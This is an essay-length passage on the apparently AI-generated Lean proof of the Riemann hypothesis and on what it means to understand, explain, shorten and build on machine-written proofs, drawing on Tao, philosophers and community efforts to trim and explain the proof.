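Three months before Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. His essay lists several goals of mathematics, including solving problems, building theories, training students and creating works of beauty. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could treat solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the rest.

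Tao expects this measure to fail under Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good once people target it. He thinks AI makes this likely for two reasons. Generative models are designed to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they tend to score well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements that are easy to quote. Checking a proof in Lean ensures that it is correct and doesn't just look correct, but not that people understand it.

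He then divides problem-solving into five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. Somebody verifies it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians accept it, which includes digesting it and using it in their own work.
5. It enters the standard theory, in its natural generality and with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Alpöge's proof had passed the second stage a day after its release. Tao considers the fifth stage the slowest and the most valuable. If AI speeds up only the early stages, proofs will pile up waiting for the later stages, which he calls "proof indigestion". This had already begun by the summer of 2026, when the online database of Erdős problems held dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert had volunteered to vouch for.

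The third stage requires more than fluent writing. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled and where the reader should slow down. Tao warns that AI can remove these signs by polishing the text. When he was young, he covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

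Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". Alpöge has said that he hasn't mastered much of the mathematics in his proof, so he would probably have failed this test in November. But he posted the library, so strangers could check it and start figuring out how the proof works. Tao's rule suits journals, which have limited space and few referees. Applying it to everything posted online would delay the explanations that Tao wants.

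### Is the Riemann result an "empty triumph"?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further than Tao. In *After Math* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog four days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, they distinguish a logical proof, which a mechanical procedure can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on, connect with what they already know and use to make progress. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution needs both, and that OpenAI has supplied only an answer. They compare it to "42", which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

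After Alpöge's release, they returned to the subject in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that proofs have been able to justify mathematical beliefs because people could understand and share them.

Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". If everyone agreed to call Alpöge's library a certificate, the Riemann hypothesis would be no less certain, and people would understand it no better or worse. De Toffoli and Duede themselves call the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes result "a genuine and important contribution", because it secures certainty. Duede and Davey had also argued that people can know a theorem through a transparent checker. A result that secures certainty about the Riemann hypothesis is not empty, so the title claims more than their argument supports.

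Their argument also makes a claim about value that rewording can't remove. They say that mathematicians set problems like the Riemann hypothesis for what they would learn by solving them. The Clay Institute says much the same about Navier–Stokes, where it wants a proof because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". This is a plausible account of why people cared about the problem, but it shows only that the understanding is missing so far. If somebody draws the ideas out of Alpöge's library next year, they will have an intelligible proof from the file that was supposed to be only an answer.

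### What follows from the Riemann hypothesis

A theorem that assumes the Riemann hypothesis now holds without that assumption if Alpöge proved the version it assumes. Mathematicians need to check which version that is, because they use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" loosely, for statements about several families of functions. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge's library covers the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions, which help number theorists study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It doesn't cover Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to larger number systems, or the L-functions of elliptic curves.

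| Result | Assumes the hypothesis for | Now holds outright? |
|---|---|---|
| A close estimate of how many primes there are up to x | The zeta function | Yes |
| Euler's list of 65 "idoneal" numbers is complete | Dirichlet L-functions | Yes |
| Every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes | Dirichlet L-functions | Yes |
| Miller's test for primes is both fast and always right | Dirichlet L-functions | Yes |
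| Artin's conjecture on primitive roots | Dedekind zeta functions | No |
| x² + y² + 10z² takes every odd value except 18 | Dirichlet L-functions and L-functions of elliptic curves | No |

Lowell Schoenfeld proved the estimate in the first row in 1976. With π(x) for the number of primes up to x, and li(x) for a standard approximation that is easy to compute, it reads:

```
|π(x) − li(x)|  <  √x · log x / (8π)      for x ≥ 2657
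```

When x is 10^100, li(x) is about 4.36 × 10^97 and the error is less than 9.2 × 10^50, so li(x) gives roughly the first 46 digits of the number of primes below 10^100. There are too many of these primes to count one by one.

Leonhard Euler's 18th-century list contains, in modern terms, the numbers that can't be written as ab + bc + ca with three different positive whole numbers. For example, 11 isn't on the list, because 1·2 + 2·3 + 3·1 = 11. The largest number on it is 1,848. Peter Weinberger showed in 1973 that the list is complete if the Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions, so a proof of that hypothesis would establish that every number above 1,848 can be written in this way.

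The result about three primes is known as the weak Goldbach conjecture. Four mathematicians derived it from the hypothesis in 1997. Harald Helfgott later wrote a long proof that doesn't use the hypothesis. Experts had not finished verifying his proof, but accepting the theorem no longer depends on that verification.

Gary Miller's test is the ancestor of the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number n is prime by using a randomly chosen second number. Passing 50 times is strong evidence that n is prime, but not proof. A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would guarantee that every composite n fails for at least one second number below 2(log n)². Passing for all of those numbers, at most about 106,000 for a 100-digit n, would then prove that n is prime. The practical benefit would be small, since three computer scientists found a fast test in 2002 that needs no unproved hypothesis.

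Artin's conjecture shows a limitation of Alpöge's theorem. The decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for 7. One case of the conjecture is that 1/p has the longest possible period for infinitely many primes p. Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture in 1967 assuming the Riemann hypothesis for certain Dedekind zeta functions. His theorem is often listed among the consequences of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but it is still conditional.

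Mathematicians can use the first four results without reading any of Alpöge's library. However, most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis and had been building on it for decades. The proof means they now know it is true, but it probably changed few of their beliefs about particular primes.

### Learning that a conjecture is false

Mathematicians learn more from an answer when they expected the opposite. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had disproved Erdős's planar unit distance conjecture, as Physics World reported. The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of such pairs grows barely faster than n. The best upper limit mathematicians had proved was proportional to n^(4/3), and some had hoped to bring it down to the level Erdős expected.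 They now know that this can't be done, and can stop trying even if they never study the disproof.

The Navier–Stokes result affected people in a similar way. Plus Maths quotes a mathematician who set aside the arguments over credit to "mourn the equations", which she had loved. She had learned from the answer alone that they can break down. (The article assures readers that weather forecasts and aircraft are unaffected.)

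Other theorems are worth much less without their proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem has few consequences of its own, so Wiles's proof mattered mainly for its methods. Other mathematicians extended them in 2001 to show that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients comes from a modular form. If Wiles's proof had been unreadable, mathematicians would have confirmed a result nearly everyone expected but learned very little they could build on.

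### Ideas to extract later

An opaque proof may still contain such methods, and people may find them later. Alpöge regards his library as a first step. He expects others to simplify the argument massively, and he intends to understand it and write it up properly. His unposted prose draft won't be much help to readers. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge said the draft was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he had been joking and that it was really about 60,000.

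The history of fifth-degree equations gives some support to the hope of extracting ideas later. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula, built from arithmetic and roots, solves these equations. It was nearly complete, but most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the result in six pages in 1824, but his proof didn't explain why some fifth-degree equations can be solved this way and others can't. Évariste Galois explained that after the original question was settled, by attaching to each equation a group of permutations of its solutions, which led to group theory. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) points out, however, that no list of solvable and unsolvable examples could have produced the concept of a group.

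Alpöge's proof has a similar history. Around 1940 André Weil used deep methods to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov reproved part of Weil's theorem by elementary means. Stepanov's proof established no new theorem, but Alpöge describes his own argument as a descendant of it.

It is too early to tell how many ideas the library contains. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the theorem from it, so anything new is probably in the estimate. For a sum over the primes up to x, Claude proposed a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge names this choice as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians. It takes one line to state, but few people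 can yet explain why it works.

In March 2026 Tao said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between previously unconnected areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports that the proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, though he stresses that he isn't a mathematician. If he is right, people may find fewer new concepts in the library than they hoped, but they have already learned that the existing tools were strong enough, which nobody knew before November.

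### Does explanation belong to the proof?

The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could immediately determine whether any mathematical statement was true. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), he argued that relying on it would be a disaster for mathematics. In his view, mathematical knowledge lies mainly in the methods and connections that proofs contain, and theorems are more like headlines. Work on Goldbach's conjecture, for example, had produced valuable methods even though nobody had proved it.

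Rav's machine gives only a yes or a no, whereas a Lean library records every step. His objection therefore applies to an opaque proof only while people can't recover its methods from the record. Someone who agrees with Rav about what proofs are for can still welcome the library if there is a reasonable chance of recovering methods from it.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning value as a source of knowledge or insight. The four-colour theorem shows that correctness isn't necessary. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof was wrong, but Appel and Haken built on its method a century later. The Riemann hypothesis makes it harder to accept that correctness isn't sufficient. A library containing a formal proof of it would let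 people know a theorem they had only believed, along with Weinberger's result and many others. The proof would have at least that much epistemic value even if nobody ever gained an insight from it.

The answer also depends on what counts as understanding a proof. Boston Review notes that philosophers have offered several accounts in recent years. In one, a reader understands a proof by reconstructing the plan behind it. In another, which the logician Jeremy Avigad has long defended, understanding consists of abilities, such as being able to outline the proof, say where it uses each assumption, and adapt it to a related problem.

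Avigad's approach makes the dispute easier to settle, because one can test each ability separately. Lean helps with one of them, since a user can delete an assumption and see which steps fail. A mathematician might know exactly where Alpöge's library uses some property of Dirichlet L-functions and still be unable to give a talk on the proof. De Toffoli and Duede's distinction between answers and solutions then becomes a matter of degree, and a proof can move gradually from one to the other.

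### Building on a proof that nobody understands

A number theorist who uses the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated loses nothing if its proof is unreadable. But Artin's conjecture needs the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. To extend the proof to that version, someone has to read the argument, find out which properties of Dirichlet L-functions it uses, and check whether Dedekind zeta functions have them too.

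Until recently, only a person who understood the proof could have done this. Alpöge expects his method to extend to Dedekind zeta functions, given more time, and an AI system might extend it without anyone following the argument. That would prove Artin's conjecture too, giving mathematicians another result they could use but not explain. How well they need to understand a proof to build on it therefore depends on how much of that work AI can do.

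Tao doubts that AI can manage for long without people digesting its proofs. He points out that AI tools learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries refining. If people stop refining, later models may have less well-organized material to learn from. This worry is reasonable but perhaps not decisive, because AlphaProof learned mostly from its own proofs in its main training phase. It still used Mathlib's definitions, though, which people had chosen with great care.

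### Who explains a closed problem?

Once a problem is solved, fewer people may want to work on it. Thurston saw this happen early in his career in the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved several dramatic theorems in quick succession. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped entering it.

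Thurston thought the field still had good questions, and he blamed its decline on his papers, which few people could follow because they relied on background he hadn't explained. He also came to see that his colleagues wanted to understand the subject for themselves, not just have the answers, and that they needed theorems of their own to advance their careers. Thurston was one person writing ordinary mathematical prose for experts. AI systems that produce hundreds of harder-to-read proofs could have the same effect on many fields at once.

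Thurston did things differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought, and sent instalments every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were beautiful but that their seminar had needed three weeks to work out a single section. They kept working on the subject even though he had already proved a central theorem, so solving a problem doesn't have to drive people away from the subject.

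Like Tao, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular films about mathematics, wants the profession to give more credit for explanation. In *If math is more than proof*, he proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit comparable to that for a new proof. Collas (2026) regards shared understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. He thinks AI is driving the cost of producing theorems towards zero, and asks whether anyone will go on paying for shared understanding.

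Bessis's own experience, which he describes in *The fall of the theorem economy*, shows how much writing out a proof can depend on such rewards. He found what he considers his best theorem just before his last invited conference talk, when he had already left academia to start a company. He added it as a remark at the bottom of his final slide. He understood the theorem perfectly well but never wrote out the proof, because he knew he would be too busy and he no longer needed a publication.

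Famous problems will probably attract people who want to explain them, whatever the rewards. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about Alpöge's proof. The AI-generated proofs in the Erdős database don't draw such crowds. A doctoral student who spent a year making one of these proofs clear would be doing what Thurston thought mathematicians were for, but would have no new theorem to put on a job application.

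## Shortening and explaining machine-written proofs

A proof stops being opaque once somebody has followed it. Alpöge expected others to simplify his argument, and they started within days. Lean users put a copy of his library in a shared repository. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, counts more than 6,000 changes merged in the first week, with peaks of 460 an hour.

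### How to shorten a formal proof

Suppose an AI system has proved a pair of inequalities like this:

```
theorem pair (a b c : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2 ∧ 2 * b * c ≤ b^2 + c^2 := by
  have h0 : 0 ≤ c^2 := sq_nonneg c
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (b - c)^2 := sq_nonneg (b - c)
  constructor
  · nlinarith [h1]
  · nlinarith [h2]
```

The claim `h0` is true, but the proof doesn't need it, so an editor can delete that line. The claims `h1` and `h2` are the same fact with different letters. A lemma can prove the inequality once, for any two numbers, and the theorem can then use it twice:

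```
lemma double_le (x y : ℝ) : 2 * x * y ≤ x^2 + y^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]

theorem pair (a b c : ℝ) :
    2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2 ∧ 2 * b * c ≤ b^2 + c^2 :=
  ⟨double_le a b, double_le b c⟩
```

Mathlib already has this lemma, under the name `two_mul_le_add_sq`. A writer who knows the library can cite it and drop `double_le` altogether.

In a large library, editors need software to find what they can delete. A program starts from the final theorem, lists every lemma its proof uses, then every lemma those proofs use, and so on. Any lemma it never reaches is dead code. The program has to work lemma by lemma, because a file may import another and use only a small part of it. An online map of Alpöge's library, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows the problem. Every file except the last is imported by at least one other, so a check of imports alone would find nothing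 to delete.

Such maps also help people decide where to start reading. The longest chain of imports in the library runs through 203 files, each relying on the one before.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Removing dead code did little to shorten the Riemann library. According to a Chinese news report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a public project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the library, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that Mathlib lacked. The proof uses nearly all of this material, so deleting the unused part would save at most about 8%, and the project never got its reduced version to compile. The wider community effort did better, presumably because it also made other kinds of edits, but by 26 November it had removed only about a fifth of the lines.

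The large reduction came with the rewrite that Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic made with Claude and posted on 25 November. It has a readable, documented edition and another written to be as short as possible.

| Version | Date | Lines in total | Lines of code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's library | 20 November | 17.5 million | – |
| After community trimming | 26 November | 13.7 million | – |
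| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | 478,000 | about 300,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | 113,000 | about 76,000 |
| Readable edition after community edits | 27 November | 480,000 | – |

Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but he described one technique that had worked well. He unrolled the definitions to turn the proof into one long, flat argument, looked for simplifications there, and then rolled the result back up into definitions and lemmas. This let him simplify across file boundaries. Suppose one file proves a bound for every whole number n, and the only file that uses the bound needs it for n = 2. Each file looks reasonable by itself, but in the flat version the general proof appears next to its single use, and a short calculation for n = 2 can replace it.

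Other parts needed different mathematics. Sernau's example is the material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, which concerns number systems built from roots of 1. The compact edition does not use this material, so it is partly a new proof.

Alpöge's library took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine. The compact version builds in one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, given a prebuilt copy of Mathlib. Reading the compact version at one line per second would take under three working days, compared with about 590 for the original.

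The proof was still opaque on the day it appeared. Claude had written all the code and documentation, with people giving direction and advice. According to the project's own description, no mathematician had read the proof through, and it came with no paper.

Shortening a proof may not require a laboratory's budget. Jay quotes a user, jychang, who was doing the same job with a single agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan. He had covered about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines when Anthropic finished first. The remaining 30% might have been the hard part, so the comparison is only suggestive.

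The community replaced its trimmed copy with Sernau's readable edition and went on editing. More than 2,000 further changes left it no shorter and reduced the number of definitions and lemmas behind the final theorem by only 1.5%. Dehaye concludes that the effort is stuck in a local minimum, where small edits no longer help and a bigger idea is needed. He had been building a shorter version of his own, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the line counts support his conclusion.

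### Accounts in prose

The first prose account was the draft that Alpöge decided not to post. Landymore reports that Alpöge had deliberately padded it to about 60,000 pages, not the 250,000 he first gave. "I figured I can't produce anything readable anyway," he explained, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Theorem 1 began with the observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

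He thought it would be wrong to post such a text. The proof was finished only on the Sunday before the release, and he felt he couldn't wait until he understood it well enough to write a proper paper. He thought the Lean code was enough to establish what the argument was.

Page counts derived from the draft are unreliable. Jay scales down the draft's page count, which he takes to be 250,000, in proportion to the code and estimates that the compact edition amounts to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. If the draft is counted as 60,000 pages instead, the same calculation gives about 310.

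Others soon asked AI systems for better accounts of the proof. The day after the release, Rubinstein had a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a day later it had grown to 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems and reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen in full, so a reader knows exactly which steps it leaves to the machine. The guide takes some of its inputs from the Lean library.

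Later accounts are shorter. Rubinstein added a 45-page outline of Sernau's version, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude that lists the steps it accepts without proof, according to McBurnett. Tao considers AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts. Kernels don't check prose, so an expert has to look for mistakes in these texts as well.

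The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to explain because it follows published papers. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had one AI agent compare selected passages of the papers with the code and a second agent challenge its findings. The agents found that some intermediate results cover only the Frey curves the proof needs, and that others use different definitions. None of the differences they examined showed an error in the papers or the code. Nobody could make such a comparison for the Riemann hypothesis because it had no earlier proof.

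### Why the Riemann hypothesis is true, as far as anyone can say

People can now explain how the theorem follows from its one hard estimate. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* starts with a sum over the primes:

```
G(y) = Σ Λ(n) · (y/n − 1)  −  y log y  +  (1 + γ) · y        (sum over n ≤ y)
```

Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, so Λ(8) = log 2 and Λ(6) = 0. The terms after the sum remove its average growth, and G(y) measures how far the primes deviate from their expected density.

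Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G whose height grows like y^r, where r is the zero's real part. If every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2, the waves grow like √y, and G(y) stays within roughly 0.046·√y of the constant log 2π. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y^0.6, which is ten billion times √y when y is 10^100.

The hard estimate rules out such waves. It takes a combination of sums like G, with positive weights, and shows that the combination stays below

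```
x^(1/2 + 9ε)
```

at every point x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2). Here ε can be as small as one likes, and there are suitable windows with Y as large as one likes. An upper limit is enough, because a wave that swings down also swings up. The positive weights ensure that a zero's contributions can't cancel. A zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2 would therefore break the limit sooner or later, so there are none. The zeros are symmetric about that line, so there are none to its left either.

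A number theorist would find most of this familiar. It is surprising that anyone could prove the estimate, and few people can explain how the proof works. Besides Claude's long chain of theta lifts, the proof uses Galois representations, which encode the symmetries of equations, and bounds from Iwasawa theory. Torres relates that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. In the same digest, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

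Jack Thorne gave a lecture in Cambridge, which Plus Maths reported on, eleven days after the release. Thorne works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, so he is among the people best placed to follow the difficult part. Experts could discuss the proof in public long before anyone had a complete prose account of it.

Within ten days, Axiom had extended the method to Dedekind zeta functions for whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody had yet formalized for the purpose. It is unclear from McBurnett's account how much of this work people did. The extension is stronger evidence that others can reuse the method than that they understand it.

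### A human-written proof for comparison

On the day Alpöge released his library, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis written without AI. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the 940-page draft for more than a decade. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had studied it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". Masullo was to spend a year at Stanford polishing it, but Vakil released it early because of Alpöge's announcement and asked people to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

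Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. According to McBurnett, about ninety people then worked with coding agents to translate the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many may be slips that an author could repair. More seriously, the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Masullo's draft was not a proof as of 30 November. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, the step is true as well, but the draft gives no independent reason to believe it.

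Masullo had expected to revise the draft for another year, so judging it is a little unfair, but comparing it with Alpöge's proof is useful. The draft was short enough for an expert to read closely, yet months of reading left a careful reader optimistic about an argument that had a hole in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities were certain of Alpöge's proof in a day, although nobody had read it. Readers of Masullo's draft can at least identify the step that fails and say what it would take to complete it, but very few people could say anything as specific about how Alpöge's hard estimate works.

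### Sphere packing and the Jacobian conjecture

Shortening a formal proof matters less to readers when they already have a good paper. In 2016 five mathematicians, including Maryna Viazovska, proved that a pattern called the Leech lattice is the densest way to pack equal balls in 24 dimensions. Their paper is under 20 pages. By Hales's count, the AI-written Lean version began at about 500,000 lines, and later work cut it to 200,000. A shorter version is easier to compile and maintain, but a student who wants to know why the Leech lattice is the densest would read the paper either way.

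The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, shows that even a result that is easy to check may still need explaining. It concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant can be undone by another polynomial map.

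An AI system found a counterexample, which mathematicians can check by multiplying out the determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place. This settles the question, but it doesn't explain where the polynomials came from or whether they belong to a larger family. Tao worked on understanding the counterexample, although others could already confirm it without his help.

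### Euclid's *Elements*, proved again

The style of AI proofs may make them harder to understand. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by having AI models write prose proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook of geometry and number theory from around 300 BC. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model saw only the statement and the definitions, postulates and earlier propositions it was allowed to cite, and it had to list everything it used.

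The team compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's English translation. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If Heath cites four results and a model cites seven, including three of Heath's, the similarity is 3/8, or 0.375.

The average similarity between Claude Opus and Heath was about 0.37, compared with about 0.68 between two runs of Claude Opus. About 40% of the AI citations went to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. About half of the models' extra citations were to results further back in the chain of reasoning behind Heath's proof. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". A model often rebuilds part of the argument from more basic facts where a person would cite a developed theorem.

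The gap between the two similarity figures is less striking than it looks. The 0.68 comes from three runs of one model, which should resemble each other, although the team found the same general pattern across models. There is only one human text, so the study can't show how much two mathematicians would differ. Heath's text also leaves many definitions and common notions uncited, while the models were told to list everything. In the three Opus runs, about 68% of the proofs followed Heath's route with finer or coarser citations, and 27% took a different route.

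Fable took a different route from Heath in 7% of its proofs, and GPT-6 Astra in 35%. Fable's proofs are the longest, averaging 702 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra's and 314 for Heath's. The share of proofs that took a different route rose with difficulty, from 10% where Heath's proof is shortest to 69% where it is longest. If research mathematics follows the same trend, readers will find AI proofs least familiar on the hardest theorems, where they need the most guidance.

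### How many fields a proof uses

Mathematicians have often said that AI proofs draw on more areas than human ones. Zador, a neuroscientist, tried to measure this with Claude's help. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned the files of five Lean proofs to those fields. AI systems had found two of the proofs, of the Riemann hypothesis and of breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. People had found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

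The Riemann proof scored highest on both of his measures. One measure counts the fields a proof covers, with a lower count when most of the steps fall in a few fields. The Riemann proof scored 12, the same as a proof whose steps are spread evenly over 12 fields. The other measure is how often a step and the step it uses belong to different fields, which was 29% of the time in the Riemann proof.

Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software did all the sorting. For Fermat and Navier–Stokes, it used only file names. Such labels can be rough. In the treemap of Alpöge's library, the classifier's label matches a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. Because the five proofs are of different theorems, we also can't separate the effect of the author from that of the subject. Alpöge's library probably covers more fields than a proof that could take its tools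 from Mathlib, because it had to include many of its own. The map fits what Nuccio said about the argument's range, but we can learn little from it about AI proofs in general.

### Shorter and easier to understand

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026) suggests treating AI proofs the way he treated computer programs in his 1980s doctoral thesis on what it means to understand a program. His software looked for familiar patterns in code and replaced each with a name, so that several lines that add up the numbers in a list might become "sum the list". He hoped the result would be shorter and clearer.

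Letovsky measures a proof's size relative to a library that its readers share. Once the library defines groups or modular forms, a proof can mention them without their definitions adding to its size. Removing repetition shortens a proof further and can reveal a pattern that deserves its own name. Finding concepts in existing proofs this way is the reverse of building from the ground up. Letovsky thinks that size clearly matters and that elegance and simplicity often come down to it, but he allows that comprehensibility and insight may not.

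Sernau's two editions show that a shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to read. The compact one has about a quarter as much code, but his team wrote the longer one for people to read. Wang and colleagues' prover had also learned to write proofs with fewer steps by packing more into each tactic. Neither kind of shortening gives the reader a new concept. In the small example above, replacing three claims with `two_mul_le_add_sq` helps only someone who knows what that name stands for.

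McBurnett reports Alpöge's view that mathematicians still lack the right concepts for this proof, and that any real difficulty is a sign of a badly chosen setup. Dehaye also thinks something is still missing, specifically in the part of the shortened proof that deals with the ordinary size of numbers rather than their divisibility by primes. That part uses a positive constant without computing it. To pass the kernel's check, the proof has to establish only that the constant is positive. At the end of November the Lean community was about to settle on a convention for this part of the library, and Dehaye asked other mathematicians to join the discussion because he thought some might disagree with the choice.
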